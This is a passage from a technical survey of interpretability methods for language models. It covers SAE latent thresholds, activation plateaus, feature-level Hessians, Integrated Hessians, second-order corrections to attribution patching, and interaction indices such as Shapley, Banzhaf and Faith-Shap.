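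Suppose the third and fourth latents of the earlier example have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each score measures how far the activation vector extends along its latent's direction. The vector then moves by −0.4 along the first direction and 0.4 along the second, a distance of 0.57. The SAE's reconstruction moves by −1.5 and 1.3 along the same directions, a distance of 1.98. The reconstruction error must change in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. An experiment that writes in the new latent activations but keeps the old reconstruction error therefore moves the vector by 1.98 instead of the 0.57 it moved in the model.

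The same thing happens in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction from entering and leaving latents typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's own activation vector, compared with 0.045 times on the ReLU pair. The standard graph has no entering latents, and its smaller steps happen to be closer to what the model does.

The agreement test covers one task and one SAE pair, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. Li predicted latents two layers ahead by converting the predicted change at the middle layer into latents and back. This gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph, 0.999 with the margin graph and 0.996 with the exact middle latents. Taking the derivative through both blocks and selecting only at the end reduced the error to 0.053. So a path through several layers should stay in the model's own activations for as long as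 possible.

The cutoff's position also depends on the SAE's training. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of another's latents. Using all of the second SAE's latents recovered 85% of the first graph's squared size, counting only the first SAE's active latents. Using only the second SAE's active latents recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of its inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Latents that just miss the cutoff in one SAE therefore represent much of what active latents represent in another.

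When one latent changes and the effect is measured across one block, most of the error in the first-order prediction comes from the SAE. Redoing the SAE's selection of active latents removes 84% of the error on the main pair, and the jumps this corrects are largely absent from the model's own activations. The jumps still matter for predicting which latents an intervention will switch on. The remaining error comes from the model, and it accounts for most of the total when many latents change at once.

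### Activation plateaus

Language models also have thresholds that are visible without an SAE. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated early activation vectors of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Rotating vectors from real text barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas rotating random vectors with the same mean and covariance began to change them immediately. The flat region around a real activation is called an *activation plateau*.

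A possible reason is error correction. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so the network has to ignore small activations to compute reliably. A random push adds a little to many features without taking any past its threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that there may be more trivial explanations.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activations in a straight line from those of one prompt to those of another with a different last word. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Models with random weights showed no plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in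 larger models.

These regions are far larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. Units can therefore switch on or off within the flat stretches.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. They repeated the interpolation while holding the output of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks at its average over the path. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs hardly changed them. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original. Attention wasn't responsible for these plateaus, although the flat ends of softmax could produce plateaus in principle.

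They also computed the Jacobian of each MLP along the path, which was small near the two real activations and peaked at the jump. The plateaus grew flatter with every layer between the change and the measurement, as they would if slopes multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers had a slope of 0.5 at the real activations and 2 at the midpoint between them, the combined slopes would be about 0.001 and 1,024. A single block could therefore look almost linear, as Li found for single latents, even when a first-order prediction across the whole network was badly wrong.

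A Jacobian computed on real text is likely to be taken on a plateau. It can correctly show that small changes do little and still miss the effect of replacing one word with another. But these experiments move the whole activation vector, so they don't show how often removing a single feature would cross the edge of a plateau.

The shape of the edge gives some information about how features share a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations along pairs of directions and fitted the edge of the plateau with

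(x₁/r₁)^p + (x₂/r₂)^p = 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the push along each direction, and r₁ and r₂ are the sizes that reach the edge alone. If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction is measured in units of its own r. If p is very large, each direction has a separate threshold.

The median p was 2.3 for directions that separate concepts such as gender or wealth, about 2.2 for the directions of frequently active SAE latents, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The result for concept directions held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It suggests that the models respond differently to feature directions than to arbitrary ones, but the difference is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along one of them to reach the edge.

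The thresholds are far from separate. At p = 2.3, two pushes that each go 74% of the way to the edge of a plateau reach it together. Either push alone would leave the output almost unchanged, and the sum of their first-order effects would also predict almost no change. On a plateau, the Jacobian and removing one feature at a time can therefore both miss an interaction between two features.

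## Second derivatives: what the Hessian adds and where it is zero

Second derivatives measure how the slope with respect to one feature changes as another feature changes. The Jacobian at a single input does not show this, so second derivatives are the natural next step. Between SAE latents on either side of an MLP block, their formula is almost as simple as the Jacobian's.

### The Hessian between features

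Let r_hj be the effect of upstream latent j on the input of hidden unit h, which is an entry of W₁D in the Jacobian's closed form. Let s_ih be the effect of the unit's output on downstream latent i, an entry of EW₂. As long as the same latents stay active on both sides,

c_i = Σ_h s_ih · σ(z_h) + constant, with z_h = Σ_j r_hj · a_j + constant.

Differentiating once with respect to a_j gives the Jacobian entry, Σ_h s_ih · σ′(z_h) · r_hj. Differentiating again with respect to a_k gives

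H_ijk = Σ_h s_ih · σ″(z_h) · r_hj · r_hk.

A hidden unit contributes to the interaction between j and k only if both latents feed it, it feeds latent i, and its input is at a point where the activation function curves. Different activation functions curve in different places:

| σ″(z) at z = | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 2 | 2 |
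| GELU | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

With k = 32, the Jacobian has at most 1,024 nonzero entries per token. Each downstream latent has 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 distinct second derivatives, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The 32 downstream latents have 16,896 in total, of which 15,872 involve two different upstream latents.

The Hessian has many entries, but computing them takes little work. In Pythia-410m, forming W₁D for the active latents takes about 134 million multiplications, and once both outer matrices are available, the whole Hessian takes about as many again. Farnik and colleagues calculated the Jacobian this way during training, so adding the Hessian to an analysis of finished SAEs should be practical. Comparing its entries with first-order effects requires multiplying H_ijk by the activations a_j and a_k, because a second derivative has different units from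 a slope.

In a gated layer, whose units compute u · σ(g), multiplication creates an additional term. If latent j has weight p_j in the value u and q_j in the gate input g, the unit's mixed derivative is

(p_j·q_k + p_k·q_j) · σ′(g) + q_j·q_k · u · σ″(g).

The first term can be nonzero wherever the gate responds to its input, even if the gate is a ReLU. For the earlier example 5a · ReLU(10b − 10), the mixed derivative is 50 when b is above 1 and zero when b is below 1. So the Hessian is nonzero for this interaction only at inputs where the gate is already open.

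### The interaction at ReLU's corner

A plain ReLU block has no multiplication, and ReLU has no curvature except at zero, where its second derivative doesn't exist. Every entry of the block's Hessian is therefore zero at almost every input, however strongly the features interact. In the AND circuit, ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), the ReLU's input is −3 when both features are off, −1 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. None of these values is zero, so the Hessian is zero in all four cases, although the mixed difference is 1.

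The interaction comes entirely from the line a + b = 1.5, where the unit switches on. For smooth functions, the mixed difference over a rectangle equals the integral of the mixed derivative over that rectangle. The same holds for ReLU if we treat its second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at zero with area 1. The line crosses the unit square from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5), and integrating the spike along this segment gives 1. Averaging Hessians over a dataset would still give zero, because real inputs almost never fall on the line.

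Finite steps avoid the problem if they are large enough to cross the corner. If we start at (1, 1) and lower each feature by the same amount, the mixed difference is 0 for steps up to 0.25, 0.2 for a step of 0.3, and 1 for steps of 0.5 or more. The step should therefore match the change we want to study, such as removing a feature. However, finite steps require a separate run of the block for each pair of features, whereas the Hessian can be computed from just the weights and one set of activations.

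### Smoothing the corner

Another remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus,

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, recommend making this replacement in a trained ReLU network only while computing explanations, so the network needs no retraining. They cite a proof that the outputs and first-order attributions change very little.

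For the AND circuit, the choice of β involves a trade-off:

| β | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Mixed derivative at (0, 0) | Mixed derivative at (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the Hessian shows the interaction, but the circuit no longer computes AND accurately. With β = 10, the circuit computes AND almost perfectly, but the Hessian is again close to zero. β = 3 is a fair compromise here only because the unit's inputs are about 1 away from the corner. In a real layer, this distance varies from unit to unit, so no single β suits all of them.

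### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues do not rely on the Hessian at the input alone. Their method, Integrated Hessians, collects second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline to the input. It starts from integrated gradients, which give each feature i an attribution φ_i(x). This attribution is itself a function of all the features, so one can apply integrated gradients to it and ask how much feature j contributed to the attribution of feature i. For two different features, the result is

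Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

where x′ is the baseline and β is now a variable of integration. The formula for Γ_ii, a feature's self term, also contains first derivatives.

The values are symmetric, so Γ_ij = Γ_ji. All the values, including the self terms, sum to f(x) − f(x′), which extends the completeness property of integrated gradients to pairs. A feature's self term is its integrated gradient minus the sum of its interactions with every other feature, so the self term equals the integrated gradient when the feature has no interactions.

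Working out the integrals for small functions shows how the values relate to the mixed difference. The baseline is (0, 0) throughout, and the ReLU circuits use the limit of very sharp softplus:

| Function | Input | Mixed difference | Γ_ab + Γ_ba | Each self term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | (3, 2) | 6 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| AND | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| OR | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.69 | 0.85, 0.85 |
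| XOR | (1, 1) | −2 | −1.12 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| a AND NOT b, as ReLU(2a − 2b − 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Unlike integrated gradients, Integrated Hessians distinguish AND from OR. In the first four rows, the interaction has the right sign, but its size does not equal the mixed difference. For the product, neither feature has any effect without the other, yet half of the output goes to the self terms. Treating a self term as the effect a feature has on its own is therefore risky, although Janizek and colleagues call it the main effect.

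The method finds nothing in the last row. The unit's input, 2a − 2b − 1, stays at −1 all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the path never reaches the corner. But b does suppress the effect of a, which would raise the output by 1 if b were absent. Integrating along a line detects only the corners that the line crosses, so it can miss this kind of inhibition.

The published experiments apply Integrated Hessians to a network's inputs rather than its internal features. On a trained XOR network, integrated gradients gave the same attributions at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction at (1, 1) only. The ordinary Hessian was near zero at all four inputs because the network's output was flat there.

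In a harder test, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on ten random features and a target that was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions, trying five kinds of interaction in turn. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose. Their method did better than the input Hessian and two methods designed for particular architectures. They write in the text that it also beat a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages joint effects over subsets of features, but in the caption of the published plot they list that index as an exception. The index was also far slower. For 500 features and 1,000 samples, it would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours because it has to rerun the network for each pair of features, whereas a GPU can compute the rows of a Hessian in parallel.

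On text, the method found interactions that make intuitive sense. A transformer classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative, with mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not". In reviews with several negative adjectives, the adjectives interacted positively because each one matters less when the others have already made the review negative. This redundancy is not visible in a list of separate attributions.

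Approximating the integral also takes computation. For a single softplus unit with d inputs, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed to approximate the integral within an error ε grows at most in proportion to dβ²/ε. Doubling β to bring softplus closer to ReLU therefore quadruples the bound.

### GELU's curvature is local

Blocks with GELU need no smoothing, but their second derivatives still describe the function only near a given input. The unit ⅓ · GELU(6a + 6b − 9) computes AND to within about 0.001, and its mixed difference is 1.00. Its mixed derivative at (1, 1) is −0.37, which has the wrong sign. GELU's input there is 3, and GELU curves slightly downwards when its input is more than about 1.4 from zero.

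Adding the second-order term can therefore make a prediction worse. Removing both features from (1, 1) produces a true change of −1.00. The first-order prediction is −4.05, and adding the second-order term makes it −4.79.

### Second-order corrections to attribution patching

Researchers have used second derivatives of internal activations mainly to correct *attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a change δ as

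∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where M is the output score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and H is its Hessian with respect to the component's activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

The Hessian of a large activation vector is too big to store, but the correction requires only Hδ, a *Hessian-vector product*. To compute it, one takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result. This takes about three times as long as attribution patching. If a single correction overshoots, one can divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. The bound on the remainder then falls in proportion to 1/K².

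Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
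| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

On Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, as in the GELU example. On factual prompts, large errors remained no matter how the correction was done. Going from one step to five should shrink the bound on the remainder 25-fold, but on Gemma-2-9B it hardly changed the error, so smooth curvature doesn't seem to explain most of the error.

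Five corrected steps take about as much compute as ten points of integrated gradients for the same head, and the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks. So when estimating the effect of one component, second derivatives add little accuracy beyond what first derivatives along the path provide. They are more useful for identifying heads whose first-order estimates may be wrong, based on the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, for example, attribution patching ranked one head that detects repeated names 27th, when its true rank was 7th. The second-order term for this head was 1.32 times the size of the first-order estimate, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

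Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. So the feature-level Hessian of one block can show how features interact in their effect on the next set of latents, but not the curvature that later layers add before those latents affect the output.

These corrections measure curvature within one component, not interactions between components. If a and b are separate components and the output is ab, the correction for each is zero, so the first-order error for removing both remains. Measuring the mixed terms for n components should take only n Hessian-vector products, because multiplying the Hessian by a change in one component gives that component's mixed derivatives with all the others. Zhang and Wang write that it would take on the order of n² products.

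An appendix of the paper describes a scheme that needs less computation, in which all components change together and a single product supplies every correction. Taken literally, this scheme would include interactions with other components in the estimated effect of removing just one. For ab at (3, 2), it would estimate the effect of removing a alone as −6 + 3 = −3, when the true effect is −6. The estimate for b would also be −3, so the two would add up to −6, the true effect of removing both.

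Random signs can separate the two kinds of term. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), G is the Hessian with one row and column per component, and z is a list of random signs, each 1 or −1. The sampled curvature of component i is

z_i · (Gz)_i = G_ii + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij · z_i · z_j.

Over many random draws, the interaction terms average to zero and leave G_ii, the component's own curvature. The interactions add only noise, and the variance of a single draw is the sum of G_ij² over all other components j. Measuring that variance could test, with little compute, whether a component interacts with any others, but it would not show which ones.

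The paper's main proposal uses no second derivatives. It measures the effects of a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error of attribution patching on the sample, and shifts the remaining estimates by that amount. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this method reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than Hessian-vector corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

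Zhang and colleagues also compared exact measurements on earlier prompts with curvature probes as ways to correct attention heads' average effects on factual prompts. The exact measurements reduced the error by 75 to 79%, and the probes by 46%. A probe measures curvature only at the starting point, while an exact measurement covers the full change. On the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the exact measurements increased the error by 52%, while the probes reduced it.

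### Factoring the Hessian of many layers

Second derivatives can also help to find features in the first place. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a 2024 post by Mack and Turner, studies a slice of about ten transformer layers. Let Δ(θ) be the change in the activations at the end of the slice when one adds a vector θ to the residual stream at the start. The method approximates this function with a single hidden layer,

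Δ(θ) ≈ Σ_l α_l · σ(v_l·θ) · u_l,

where each v_l is an input direction, u_l the output direction it leads to, and α_l the strength of the connection.

If σ is linear, the best fit comes from the singular vectors of the Jacobian. But a matrix can be factored in more than one way. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, and also uuᵀ + vvᵀ for any perpendicular unit vectors u and v. Requiring perpendicular factors helps pick out one solution, but it limits the number of features to the number of dimensions, and features in superposition are not perpendicular.

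With σ(x) = x², the fit uses the Hessian instead, which is a three-dimensional array because Δ has many outputs. The task is to write this array as a sum of terms α_l · u_l ⊗ v_l ⊗ v_l, whose entries are products of one coordinate from each vector. Such a sum is usually unique even if the directions overlap somewhat, so second derivatives can identify features that the Jacobian leaves ambiguous. Each round of the algorithm makes the input directions perpendicular, so that they don't all converge on the same one, then updates the input and output directions simultaneously. With 4,096 dimensions, the full array would have about 69 billion entries, but the updates need only Hessian-vector products.

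A third version uses σ(x) = eˣ − 1, which involves derivatives of every order but needs only gradients to train. In tests on new prompts, directions from this exponential version steered a chat model best, followed by those from the quadratic version and then the linear one.

Although this method factors a Hessian, it doesn't produce a list of interacting features. The fitted function is a sum of terms that each depend on a single direction, so it represents the slice as a set of separate gates. If the model multiplied two features a and b, the quadratic version would need the directions a + b and a − b, because ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]. A researcher who labelled those two directions as features would miss that the model combines a with b.

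### Determinants of the Jacobian

Some recent work looks for joint structure in the Jacobian itself, by computing the determinants of its square submatrices, which are known as *minors*. For two outputs and two inputs, the minor is

J_1a · J_2b − J_1b · J_2a.

The determinant of the Jacobian is zero if the two outputs respond to a and b in the same proportions. Otherwise, its absolute value is the factor by which the network scales the area of a small square of changes in a and b when mapping it to the two outputs.

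The idea comes from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. In the theorem's construction, most hidden units are locally constant at any given input, so at most one of the largest minors is nonzero. In *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, Freedman (2024) suggests looking for a similar concentration in trained networks. He imagines four neurons that detect lines in a picture of a face and feed three neurons in the next layer. The Jacobian between the two layers has 18 two-by-two minors. If only the six that involve one pair of later neurons are large, that pair might be responding to a nose, while the other pairs find nothing they were trained to detect.

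Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, found such concentration in small GELU networks with three inputs and one hidden layer, trained on a version of XOR. After training, more minors were close to zero and a few were very large. They describe the patterns that remain after accounting for rows near zero as "2-body" and "3-body" behaviour, which might suggest interactions between features.

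The minors contain only first-order information, however. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, write each minor of such a hidden layer as

(product of the slopes σ′ of the chosen hidden units) × (determinant of their weights to the chosen inputs).

This formula contains no second derivative. One inactive unit can bring every minor that includes it close to zero, so activation sparsity alone can concentrate the minors. The paper also proposes a concentration scale from 0, when all minors are equally large, to 1, when a single minor accounts for everything. This scale makes networks of different sizes easier to compare, but doesn't change what the minors measure.

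A minor can be large when two features don't interact and zero when they interact strongly. If the two outputs are a and b, the minor is 1, although neither output combines the features. If both outputs are ab, the minor is 0 at every input, although both outputs multiply the features together. Freedman and Mulligan themselves say that an analysis based on Jacobians misses large-scale information. For 32 upstream and 32 downstream latents, all 246,016 two-by-two minors are calculated from the same 1,024 slopes. The 15,872 mixed derivatives cannot be calculated from those slopes.

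## Interaction indices from removing features in groups

Derivatives describe a network near one input or along one path. To find out what happens when certain features are missing, we can remove them in every combination and compare the results. This requires no derivatives, so it works equally well for ReLU, TopK and softmax, and it accounts for any threshold that a removal crosses. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and different reasonable ways of summarising the results can give different values, and even opposite signs, for the same interaction.

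### From coalitions to Möbius terms

For d features present on some input, the *set function* v assigns each coalition S of these features the network's response when the features in S keep their values and the rest of the d features are removed. The response could be a downstream feature or a score computed from the model's output. The function has 8 values for three features and 65,536 for 16.

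The Möbius transform, known in game theory from the work of John Harsanyi, rewrites a set function as a sum of contributions from groups. A single feature's term is v(a) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. A pair's term is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), the mixed difference with all the other features removed. The general formula is

m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T),

where |S| is the number of features in S. Each term is what a group contributes beyond the contributions of its own subgroups, and adding up the terms of all the groups inside S gives back v(S). For the product abc, the only nonzero term belongs to the group of all three.

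The Möbius terms lose no information, but there is one for every coalition. The term for a pair also describes the network with all other features removed, which may be very different from the network on the actual input.

### Averaging over backgrounds

Interaction indices address the second problem by averaging. For a *background* T, a coalition of the other features, the mixed difference is

Δ_ab(T) = v(T ∪ ab) − v(T ∪ a) − v(T ∪ b) + v(T).

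The main indices for a pair are all averages of Δ_ab(T), and differ only in how much weight they give each background. The formulas that Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, set out give these weights when there are 16 features:

| Index for a pair | How the weight depends on background size | Weight with no others present | Weight with all 14 others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | Only the empty background counts | 100% | 0% |
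| Banzhaf | Every background counts equally, so most of the weight is on sizes near 7 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| Shapley interaction | Every size counts equally | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Shapley-Taylor | Falls steadily as size grows | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Faith-Shap | Highest for medium sizes | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The last column shows the weight each index gives to the experiment that interpretability researchers usually run, which removes two features from an otherwise intact network. None of these weights is above 7%.

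The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap weights in the table are for the case where pairs are the largest groups scored. Both indices require a choice of maximum group size because they spread the effects of larger groups over the smaller ones.

The indices come from axioms. All four satisfy linearity (the scores for a sum of two set functions are the sums of the scores), symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and the dummy axiom (a feature with no effect gets zero). Other axioms separate them:

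- *Efficiency*: the scores of all groups up to the maximum size add up to v(all) − v(∅). Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap satisfy this, and the other two don't.
- *Recursion*: the score of a pair is the score a has when b is present minus the score it has when b is absent. The Shapley interaction and Banzhaf indices satisfy this.
- *2-efficiency*: if a and b merge into one feature, its score is the sum of their separate scores. Only Banzhaf satisfies this.
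- *Interaction distribution*: an effect that needs a group larger than the maximum size goes entirely to groups of the maximum size. Only Shapley-Taylor satisfies this.

For single features, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency leave only one possibility, the Shapley value. For pairs they leave many, so each index needs a further condition. Tsai and colleagues consider recursion and interaction distribution less natural than the original axioms. They require instead that the scores be the coefficients of the best approximation to v by a sum of single and pair terms. The approximation must be exact for the full and empty coalitions and may be inexact elsewhere. Weighting all coalitions equally gives a variant, Faith-Banzhaf. (*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes Integrated Hessians as the continuous counterpart of Shapley-Taylor.)

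### Two out of three

Suppose a downstream feature is 1 when at least two of a, b and c are present, and 0 otherwise. The circuit ReLU(a + b + c − 1) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2) computes this. When c is absent, the output requires both a and b, so they form an AND with a mixed difference of 1. When c is present, either is enough, so they form an OR with a mixed difference of −1. The table gives the scores when all three features are present on the input, with the AND of all three for comparison:

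| Function and group | Möbius | Banzhaf | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three, each feature | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two of three, each pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| AND of three, each feature | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| AND of three, each pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For the two-of-three rule, the Möbius term suggests that a and b are both needed, while removing them from the intact input gives an interaction of −1, which suggests that either can substitute for the other. Three of the indices give 0 because these two cases cancel, so a score of 0 does not mean that the features act separately.

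The scores for single features also need careful interpretation. Faith-Shap gives each feature in the AND a score of −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output. These negative scores offset the pair scores, which add up to 1.5, so that the total matches the output of 1.

With three features, a pair has only two possible backgrounds, and Banzhaf, Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap weight them equally. These indices can disagree when there are more features. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so one would expect a pair to score about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and the Shapley interaction index gives 0. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. One person working alone achieves nothing, so it gives individuals a score of zero and divides the whole output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. The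 example is a fair criticism of Shapley-Taylor if large teams are what matter, but the index deliberately gives more weight to small ones.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed score is the wrong way to summarize a pair. For each pair, they report both the largest positive and the largest negative mixed difference over all backgrounds. When the response is the output itself, these are +1 and −1 in the two-of-three rule, and they do not cancel as they would in an average. They ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 attention heads from the Mary and John task and could separate redundant backup heads from heads that work jointly. Each extreme depends on a single background, so it is more sensitive to noise than an average.

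### What a removed feature becomes

To remove a feature, researchers usually replace its value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. For a product ab with baseline values a′ and b′, the mixed difference is (a − a′)(b − b′). At (a, b) = (3, 2), it is 6 if both baselines are zero, 2 if they are averages of 1 and 1, and −2 if they are averages of 1 and 3. The last result is negative because a is above its average and b is below its average.

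The baseline can also change which groups seem to interact. For example, the XOR of three features is 1 when an odd number are present. At an input where all three are present, a zero baseline gives each pair a Möbius term of −2 and the triple a term of 4. Aghilar and colleagues instead replace each removed feature with 0 or 1 at random and average the results. The average output is 1/2 unless all three features are kept, so the pair terms are zero and the triple's term is 1/2. The Shapley interaction score for each pair is 0 with the zero baseline and 1/4 with random replacement. Aghilar and colleagues write that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs zero in the random case. This is true if the indices are computed for groups of up to three features, but if they are limited to pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4.

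Zero is a natural baseline for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs. It is less natural for an attention head or an MLP block, because their outputs are rarely zero and later layers may depend on their usual values. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) therefore uses averages and values from other prompts. It studies early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a range of years. Removing MLP 1 lowers the score for correct years by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The mixed difference is −0.216, so each block partly compensates when the other is removed. For other pairs, such as MLP 0 and MLP 1, the mixed difference is positive because removing the earlier block already takes away some of the later one's input.

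No baseline guarantees realistic activations. A random coalition drawn from 16 features leaves out about eight, and the resulting activations may never occur in ordinary use. On real text, activations tend to be on plateaus where small changes have little effect, and removing eight strong features could easily move them off. If that happens, the Banzhaf score mostly describes how features interact at activations unlike those real text produces.

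### Finding interactions with fewer runs

A hundred features form about 79 million groups of up to five, so nobody can score every group. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by assuming that only a few groups matter. They write the set function as a Fourier sum,

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} · F(T),

in which the term for a group T changes sign whenever one of its members is added or removed. The Fourier coefficients contain the same information as the Möbius terms but are less sensitive to noise. The Möbius term of five features adds and subtracts 32 model outputs, so independent noise in the outputs grows by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, which doesn't amplify the noise. The standard indices follow from the coefficients by simple formulas. The Banzhaf score of a pair, for instance, is four times its coefficient.

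SPEX chooses which features to mask so that the model's outputs can be used to compute sums of coefficients over different sets of groups. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. Changing the masks in a planned way flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which features are in its group. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so the group can be identified even when the model's outputs are noisy.

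Kang and colleagues use this method on about 1,000 features, while earlier software for interaction indices stopped at around 20. In one example, a question about 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The method can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and it still needs tens of thousands of model runs.

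*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a second regularity: when a large group has a strong coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one member usually do too. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, this held for more than 80% of the subgroups checked. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one prediction, are good at learning such hierarchies. ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions, trains the trees to predict its responses, and computes the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients are usually enough. The resulting approximation predicted responses to new coalitions roughly 15 to 25% better than a sparse linear model. But the trees do poorly when strong interactions have no strong subgroups, as with the XOR of three features, whose only Fourier coefficient apart from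 a constant belongs to the triple.

SPEX masks parts of the input, such as words, sentences or image patches, not internal features. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to internal components, but these were attention heads, not SAE latents. They took the 96 heads in three adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They did this for early, middle and late layers. When they removed heads to shrink the model, choosing them with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on new questions than choosing them with the linear model. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the late layers.

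Some of those interactions may come from how the experiment removed heads. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate. If a layer had two heads that each contributed 1 to a sum, keeping both would give 2, and so would keeping either one after scaling. The mixed difference would be −2 even though the heads simply add. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why interactions grew in later layers, but it makes their absolute size hard to interpret.

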